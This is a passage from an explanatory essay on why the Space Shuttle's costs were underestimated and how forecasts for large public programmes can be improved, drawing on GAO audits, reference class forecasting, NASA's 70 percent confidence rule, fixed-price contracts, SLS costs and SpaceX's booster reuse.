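The case for honest error is strongest for the cost of the work between flights. Nobody had brought a winged spacecraft back from orbit, refurbished it and launched it again, so NASA had no direct record of what this would cost. Woods (2003) reports that NASA expected the early two-stage design to make at least 100 flights over ten years before any major refurbishment. Thompson told the board that the designers had put the 100-flight figure in the specification mainly to see whether it would expose any problems. He could not remember anyone reporting that it did.

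The designers seem to have been sincerely wrong about how long parts would last. Some of NASA's other mistakes, such as budgeting too much for new ground equipment, did not help sell the Shuttle. Thompson called it delusional to expect a new spacecraft to be cheap and easy to operate, but said the first studies of a new vehicle always conclude that it will be.

There was some relevant experience, however. NASA rejected GAO's comparison with the staff needed to launch a Titan rocket and trusted its own plan over the record of the most similar systems available, which came very close to the planning fallacy.

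A lack of precedent is also a much better reason for a wide range of estimates than for a low estimate. In December 1971 NASA gave the White House operating costs that differed by only $100,000 per flight between some sizes of Shuttle, and nobody could have known the costs that precisely. In his lecture Logsdon asked whether NASA, as the government's leading technical organisation, had lost its integrity by presenting such figures. Overconfidence could also explain them, but the officials who sent the figures gave no sign of how uncertain the estimates were.

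### What the spending limit explains

NASA's estimates fell quickly after the OMB told the agency in 1971 that it could have only about $5 billion to develop the Shuttle. Logsdon showed his students a chart from November 1971 on which George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, put the full-size Shuttle at $8 billion. Within three weeks, Logsdon said, the figure was $5 billion, though NASA's letter of 29 December gave $5.5 billion. The disposable tank had already brought some real savings, but Logsdon thought engineers should be nervous about any claim to have halved a project's cost and complexity in six months.

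Estimators who know the limit can produce lower estimates without being dishonest. Prince describes a bias called anchoring, in which a number people have heard influences their own estimate. Estimators who have heard that a project should cost $100 million will give a much lower figure than those who have heard $500 million. NASA's staff knew that the limit was about $5 billion. Anchoring and deliberate trimming would both have produced estimates close to that limit, so the figures alone are not evidence for one over the other.

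The limit also affected the design. Flax's panel warned that NASA had already accepted extra technical, operational and economic risks to reduce spending in the most expensive years. In 1988 the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Big Ideas on the Cheap Exact High Price Later* called the limit a "budgetary straitjacket" that had kept managers from choosing the best design.

Thompson disagreed, telling the board that "NASA built exactly the vehicle it wanted to build". He thought the fully reusable Shuttle would have cost even more per flight because it would have needed a second complex vehicle just to help launch the orbiter, although NASA's analysis had not shown that it would cost more.

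Figures from 1993 give him some support. The marginal cost of a flight, which included the disposable tank, was only about 11 percent of the average operating cost. About two-thirds of the contract staff worked mainly on launching, flying and maintaining the Shuttle, and a fully reusable design would have needed people for that work too. The cheaper design therefore cannot explain most of the cost of flying.

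The limit better explains which costs officials watched. Thompson said the OMB placed five or six people in his office, probably for about two years, to track how NASA was spending the development money. There is no sign that anyone watched the cost per flight as closely. NASA also kept within its yearly limits by postponing work, which raised costs in later years. The result was a modest overrun on development and an enormous one on operations, as we would expect from Logsdon's explanation.

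His explanation also makes the flight forecasts easier to understand, because the OMB's demand for an economic case gave NASA a strong reason to count every mission that anyone might want. The political scientist W. Henry Lambright judges that Fletcher won approval by designing a programme the OMB would accept, but "offered too much". Lambright's account includes both the pressure of the limit and misrepresentation, which are difficult to separate in practice. Flyvbjerg has also moved towards a mixed view. His *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that political bias is usually the main cause in big, strategically important projects, but that sincere errors of judgement probably also contribute.

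Logsdon has kept to his main argument. According to MIT Technology Review, he set out the conflicting reasons for building the Shuttle in an article for the magazine in 1971, before Nixon approved the Shuttle. He later wrote that his 2015 book on Nixon's space policy changed the conclusions of his 1986 article "only slightly". *Was the Space Shuttle a Mistake?* (2011) criticises the government for letting jobs and the 1972 election influence a choice that would matter for decades. Nixon left office in 1974 and Fletcher left NASA in 1977, so neither was in charge when the first flight had to be paid for.

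## How can estimates for large public programmes be made more accurate?

NASA's programmes usually cost more than NASA first tells Congress. GAO's *NASA Program Costs* (1992) compared the first and latest estimates for 29 programmes that began between 1977 and 1991. The estimates had risen for 25 of them, in one case by 426 percent, and the median change was an increase of 77 percent. They rose by these amounts even though NASA had already included reserves for problems and delays.

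GAO's figures are in then-year dollars, so they can't be compared directly with the Shuttle's smaller real development overrun of 15 to 30 percent. NASA's first estimates allowed for expected inflation, but not for prices that rose faster or for delays that pushed work into later years. Measured the same way, the Shuttle's overrun would fall between its real overrun and 92 percent, the amount by which the final $9.9 billion exceeded the original $5.15 billion.

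The Shuttle also made other programmes more expensive. Nine of the 29 programmes cost more because of launch delays, mostly after the loss of Challenger. The Hubble Space Telescope waited about four years, which added over $300 million. The accident also forced NASA to give the Galileo probe a less powerful rocket stage and a longer route to Jupiter, at a cost of about $480 million. The science programmes paid these costs, so totals of Shuttle spending leave them out.

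Only two programmes stayed within their first estimates without large cuts to what they would deliver, and in both, people were largely repeating work they knew. One was the replacement orbiter, Endeavour, which cost $1.8 billion against an estimate of $2.1 billion. Its contractor had built orbiters before, and Congress had provided all the money before NASA awarded the contract. The other was a research satellite, which had an experienced team and an existing spacecraft design.

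### Recent cost growth at NASA

GAO now assesses NASA's major projects every year, and its latest assessment, *NASA* (2026), shows much less cost growth. The 18 projects in development had a combined baseline (the official starting estimate) of $28.7 billion and had exceeded it by $4.7 billion, or 16 percent. Orion, the crew capsule for the Artemis Moon missions, accounted for $3.5 billion of that overrun. Excluding Orion, the overrun would be about 6 percent.

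Some of these projects had only just set their baselines and could still overrun. GAO's *NASA* (2025) is a better guide because it covers 53 projects that had finished development since 2009 or were close to finishing. Cost growth was below 15 percent for 30 of them, and three Artemis projects accounted for almost half of the total overrun.

Baselines can also miss growth that happened before NASA set them. In 2026 NASA announced plans to cancel or repurpose four pieces of Artemis hardware: a rocket stage, an adapter, a launch tower and a space station module. The contracts had started at a combined $2.9 billion, according to *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds*. By the time of the announcement they were worth $5.9 billion, according to NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects After Mission Termination* (2026).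 But GAO lists the three projects that included this hardware with overruns of 6 percent or less, most likely because NASA set the baselines after much of the growth had happened.

### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting estimates a project from the outcomes of similar finished projects, rather than from its own plan. The forecaster works out how far each finished project exceeded its estimate and ranks the results. The forecaster then decides how much risk of an overrun is acceptable and raises the new project's estimate to match. If a 20 percent risk is acceptable, the estimate is raised by the percentage that would have been enough for 80 percent of the past projects.

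Applying GAO's median to the Shuttle is simple:

$5.15 billion × 1.77 = $9.1 billion

If the Shuttle resembled the programmes on GAO's list, this budget would have had about an even chance of being enough. A cautious official who wanted a 70 percent chance would have set aside $12.5 billion, because costs grew by 143 percent or less in 21 of the 29 programmes.

The forecast of $9.1 billion in 1971 dollars would have been 36 to 54 percent too high. NASA spent $9.9 billion, which is equivalent to $5.9–6.7 billion in 1971 dollars. NASA also could not have made this forecast in 1972, because none of GAO's programmes had begun.

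The result also depends heavily on the choice of projects. Prince and Smart, in *Being Certain About Uncertainty*, studied 132 projects, mostly NASA's, and found median growth of 35 percent and mean growth of 56 percent. NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015) lists just two large NASA projects from the 1960s, which grew by an average of 179 percent. The 258 transport projects that Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl examined cost an average of 28 percent more than their estimates, after inflation. Each record gives a different forecast for the Shuttle:

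| Reference class | Cost growth | Forecast in 1971 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 258 transport projects (mean) | 28% | $6.6 billion |
| Prince and Smart's 132 projects (median) | 35% | $7.0 billion |
| Prince and Smart's 132 projects (mean) | 56% | $8.0 billion |
| GAO's 29 NASA programmes (median) | 77% | $9.1 billion |
| Two large NASA projects of the 1960s (mean) | 179% | $14.4 billion |

Roads, railways and bridges gave the best forecast, which must be partly luck. The worst came from the only one of the table's NASA records that existed in 1972. All five classes moved the estimate in the right direction, but an advocate could have chosen the smallest increase and an opponent the largest.

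Adding a fixed percentage to every estimate works better for an agency's whole budget than for a single project. Prince and Smart calculate that if NASA added 50 percent to every estimate, its average overrun would be around zero. Individual projects would still miss their estimates badly, because the cost changes in Prince and Smart's data ranged from a 27 percent saving to a 498 percent overrun. Managers might also spend the extra money once they knew they had it.

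### Budgeting for a 70 percent chance

Since 2009 NASA has generally required its larger projects to have a 70 percent chance of meeting both their budget and their schedule. The project team lists all the work that remains before operations begin, with the cost and duration of each task. Delays raise some costs, such as wages, but not others, such as materials. The team then adds the risks it knows about and gives each figure a range from optimistic to pessimistic.

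Software simulates the project thousands of times, choosing random values from these ranges. NASA picks a budget and a date that 70 percent of the simulated projects meet. It normally gives the project at least enough money for a 50 percent chance of finishing without more, and managers above the project hold the rest of the budget in reserve.

Meeting both cost and schedule targets is harder than meeting either one. If cost and schedule were unrelated, a project would need about an 84 percent chance of meeting each target to have a 70 percent chance of meeting both, because 0.84 × 0.84 is roughly 0.7. In practice, delays raise costs, so projects that miss one target often miss the other, and the chance needed for each is between 70 and 84 percent.

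NASA had used a simpler version in the 1960s, with optimistic, likely and pessimistic figures for each task. It abandoned this in 1967 because it thought the improvement in accuracy did not justify the expense.

The early results of the 2009 rule looked good, but some projects were measured from new baselines set after they had already overrun. NASA's Office of Inspector General found that five of the first ten projects to launch had gone over budget, only two of them by more than 10 percent. In the previous decade, 85 percent of large projects had gone over budget, and average cost growth was 53 percent. The Mars Science Laboratory, which carried the Curiosity rover, is listed among the ten with an overrun of 3 percent, but it overran its 2006 baseline by 83 percent.

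Later studies disagree about whether the rule works. Lang, Hunt and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of policy changes on NASA science mission cost & schedule growth*, concluded that NASA's new policies had reduced overruns on science missions. Prince (2019), in *The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy*, found no effect. Development costs grew by an average of 28.0 percent on 13 missions that had used the analysis and 27.5 percent on 25 that had not. Growth varied so much between missions that this comparison would probably have missed an improvement of less than about 20 percentage points.

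The choice of baseline may explain much of the disagreement. Prince measured growth from each project team's own estimate, while NASA's commitment to Congress also includes the reserves. For one group of 13 science missions, average growth was 20 percent from the teams' estimates but 4.5 percent from the commitments. The rule may have made NASA's commitments more realistic without making its engineers better at estimating. That would still be useful to Congress, which provides the money.

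The simulation can only be as good as the figures people put into it. The inspector general found that several teams had used it to justify an estimate they already had rather than to work out the budget they needed. Orion went through the process in 2015, and its development cost still grew by 51 percent.

### Independent estimates

Prince and Smart argue that the worst overruns happen when senior managers hear only from a project's supporters. Their clearest example is the James Webb Space Telescope, which NASA began planning in 1996. NASA's leaders told a team that included Prince to show how to build it for $1 billion. The simpler Hubble had cost more than $3.3 billion to develop, in 1996 dollars, but the team's report described the Webb telescope's costs as "realistic and conservative". By 2011 NASA expected Webb to cost $8.8 billion over its lifetime.

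An outside estimator could have spotted this error by looking up what Hubble had cost. However, Prince and Smart's case for independent estimates rests mainly on examples, not on a comparison of projects with and without them. The projects that need the most attention are also hard to identify in advance. Prince and Smart's statistical model caught only 7 of the 17 projects whose costs more than doubled, and wrongly flagged 11 others.

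RAND and the president's science advisers questioned the Shuttle's projected savings before Nixon approved it. But independent advice makes little difference when officials have other reasons to go ahead, as Nixon did.

### Fixed-price contracts

Under a fixed-price contract, the company agrees to do the work for a set amount and pays for any overrun itself. This gives it a reason to estimate carefully and control its costs, which a cost-plus contract mostly lacks. NASA used fixed prices when it hired SpaceX and Boeing to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, but mainly cost-plus contracts for Orion. The figures come from GAO:

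| | Original value | Latest value | Increase | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX crew contract | $2.60 billion | $2.76 billion | 6% | 3½ years |
| Boeing crew contract | $4.23 billion | $4.56 billion | 8% | about 9 years |
| Orion, whole project | $11.28 billion | $14.76 billion | 31% | 3 years |

The fixed prices changed little, but the schedules slipped. Orion's mission is also harder, because it has to carry people around the Moon and back. The first two rows show only what NASA agreed to pay, and the companies' own costs could be much higher.

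Fixed prices work best when the buyer knows what it wants. If NASA changes its requirements, the company can ask for more money, and GAO warns that this could happen with the fixed-price contracts for the Artemis Moon landers. In 1972 nobody had built a reusable orbiter, so a sensible company would have demanded a very high fixed price or refused to bid, while a desperate one might have bid too low and run out of money. NASA can reject bids it does not believe, as it did around 1992 for a system to handle data from Earth-observing satellites.

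A fixed price also does nothing to correct a bad forecast, as NASA found after it set fixed prices for Shuttle flights in 1977.

### The flights that nobody could forecast

All these remedies mainly improve development budgets, but the Shuttle's largest error was elsewhere. Adding GAO's 77 percent to the development estimate would have raised it by $4 billion, or about $7 million for each of the 581 planned flights. That would have increased the programme cost per flight implied by the 1972 plan from $24 million to $31 million. The actual figure was about $340 million in the same prices.

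NASA's 70 percent rule would not have helped the Shuttle much, because the analysis it requires stops when operations begin. NASA has long left later costs out of its estimates. GAO found that the first estimates for 11 of 29 NASA programmes were incomplete. For one X-ray telescope, NASA did not include 15 years of operating and servicing costs until three years after the programme was approved, which added $3.2 billion to the estimate.

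Reference class forecasting relies on records of similar projects, but nobody had operated a reusable spacecraft before the Shuttle. The closest records would have been little help. The country's launch rate in the late 1960s made NASA's plan look reasonable, and the X-15 rocket planes had each flown about seven times a year. At that rate, NASA's five planned orbiters would have made 35 flights a year, almost eight times the Shuttle's actual average.

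When there is no good reference class, forecasters can at least work out how far off an estimate can be before the programme no longer pays for itself, as Mathematica did with its break-even flight rate. Officials could then have asked whether they would still want the Shuttle if it flew only ten times a year.

### The Space Launch System

When NASA began developing the Space Launch System (SLS), the large rocket for Artemis, it could use the Shuttle as a reference class for operating costs. The SLS uses engines and boosters derived from the Shuttle's, but NASA discards them after each flight. In 2021, NASA's Office of Inspector General estimated that producing and operating one SLS with an Orion capsule would cost $4.1 billion per mission for the first four missions.

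NASA's Office of Inspector General later raised this figure to at least $4.2 billion per flight, including ground systems. Neither figure includes development, on which NASA had spent $42 billion. Spreading that over four missions would bring the total to $14.7 billion per flight. Over ten missions, the total would be $8.4 billion per flight if nothing else changed.

The rocket accounts for rather more than half of the $4.2 billion, though news reports sometimes give that figure as the cost of the rocket alone, as Payload's *NASA Inspector General Highly Critical of SLS Spending* does. According to *Audit calls NASA's goal to reduce Artemis rocket costs 'highly unrealistic'* (2023), one SLS would still cost more than $2.5 billion under a proposed fixed-cost contract. NASA had hoped that buying launches as a service would halve the price, but SpaceNews reported that the inspector general expected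 it to stay above $2 billion for the foreseeable future. A new contract cannot save much if the company still has to build a huge rocket for every flight and keep a specialised workforce between flights.

NASA has flown the SLS twice, with almost three and a half years between the launches. In February 2026 it dropped plans for an upgraded version, partly to launch more often, and it now aims for about one flight a year after Artemis III. If NASA achieves that rate, the average cost per flight should fall. The $4.2 billion estimate predates this change.

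NASA could still do much more to show the full cost of its missions. In 2019, GAO recommended that NASA estimate the life-cycle cost of the first Artemis Moon landing, but as of May 2026 it had not done so.

### SpaceX's reused boosters

SpaceX's Falcon 9 shows that a partly reusable rocket can fly very often. The company launched its Falcon rockets about 165 times in 2025, more than 35 times the Shuttle's average yearly rate. By March 2026 one booster had flown 34 times, according to the investor newsletter longyield. The Shuttle's five orbiters averaged 27 flights each over thirty years. However, Falcon 9's boosters face less heat on the way down than the orbiters did, because they do not reach orbit. The second stage does reach orbit, and SpaceX still discards it after each launch.

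The list price of a Falcon 9 launch is about $74 million, but the cost to SpaceX is uncertain. The same newsletter estimates that one more flight with a well-used booster costs less than $28 million. If that is right, the marginal cost is less than half the Shuttle's $63 million in 1993, even before adjusting for inflation since 2010. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Shuttle, which carried a crew and could lift a heavier load. It suggests that SpaceX's biggest advantage may be the number of flights over which it spreads its fixed costs.

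SpaceX's accounts do not settle the question. Its launch business took in about $4.1 billion in 2025 and lost money, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX's Money-Losing Rockets Are Biggest Asset in AI Dream* (2026). Falcon 9 flights may still be profitable, because the business may have other expenses, such as developing new rockets. Dividing the revenue by roughly 170 launches gives an average of $24 million each. That average is not the cost of a launch. It is not the price either, because 122 of the launches carried satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's own internet service, and brought the launch business no revenue, according to the blog Live in the Future. Dividing the revenue by the other 48 launches gives about $85 million each.

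Starlink also gave SpaceX enough work for its rockets. SpaceX itself accounts for almost three-quarters of the demand for its launches, whereas NASA's plan for the Shuttle depended on satellites that other people might never build. SpaceX had also sold Falcon 9 launches for years before it reused a booster, so it could learn what reuse cost without depending on it. NASA could not do this because it designed the orbiter for reuse from the start.

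Lower costs have not always meant lower prices: New Space Economy reports that Falcon 9's price rose as SpaceX got better at reusing boosters. An agency planning a reusable rocket can therefore learn from Falcon 9 how often such a rocket can fly and what customers will pay, but not what it costs to operate. Kasaboski, Baugh and Taylor (2026), in *SpaceX IPO*, found that even SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing left important questions about those costs unanswered.
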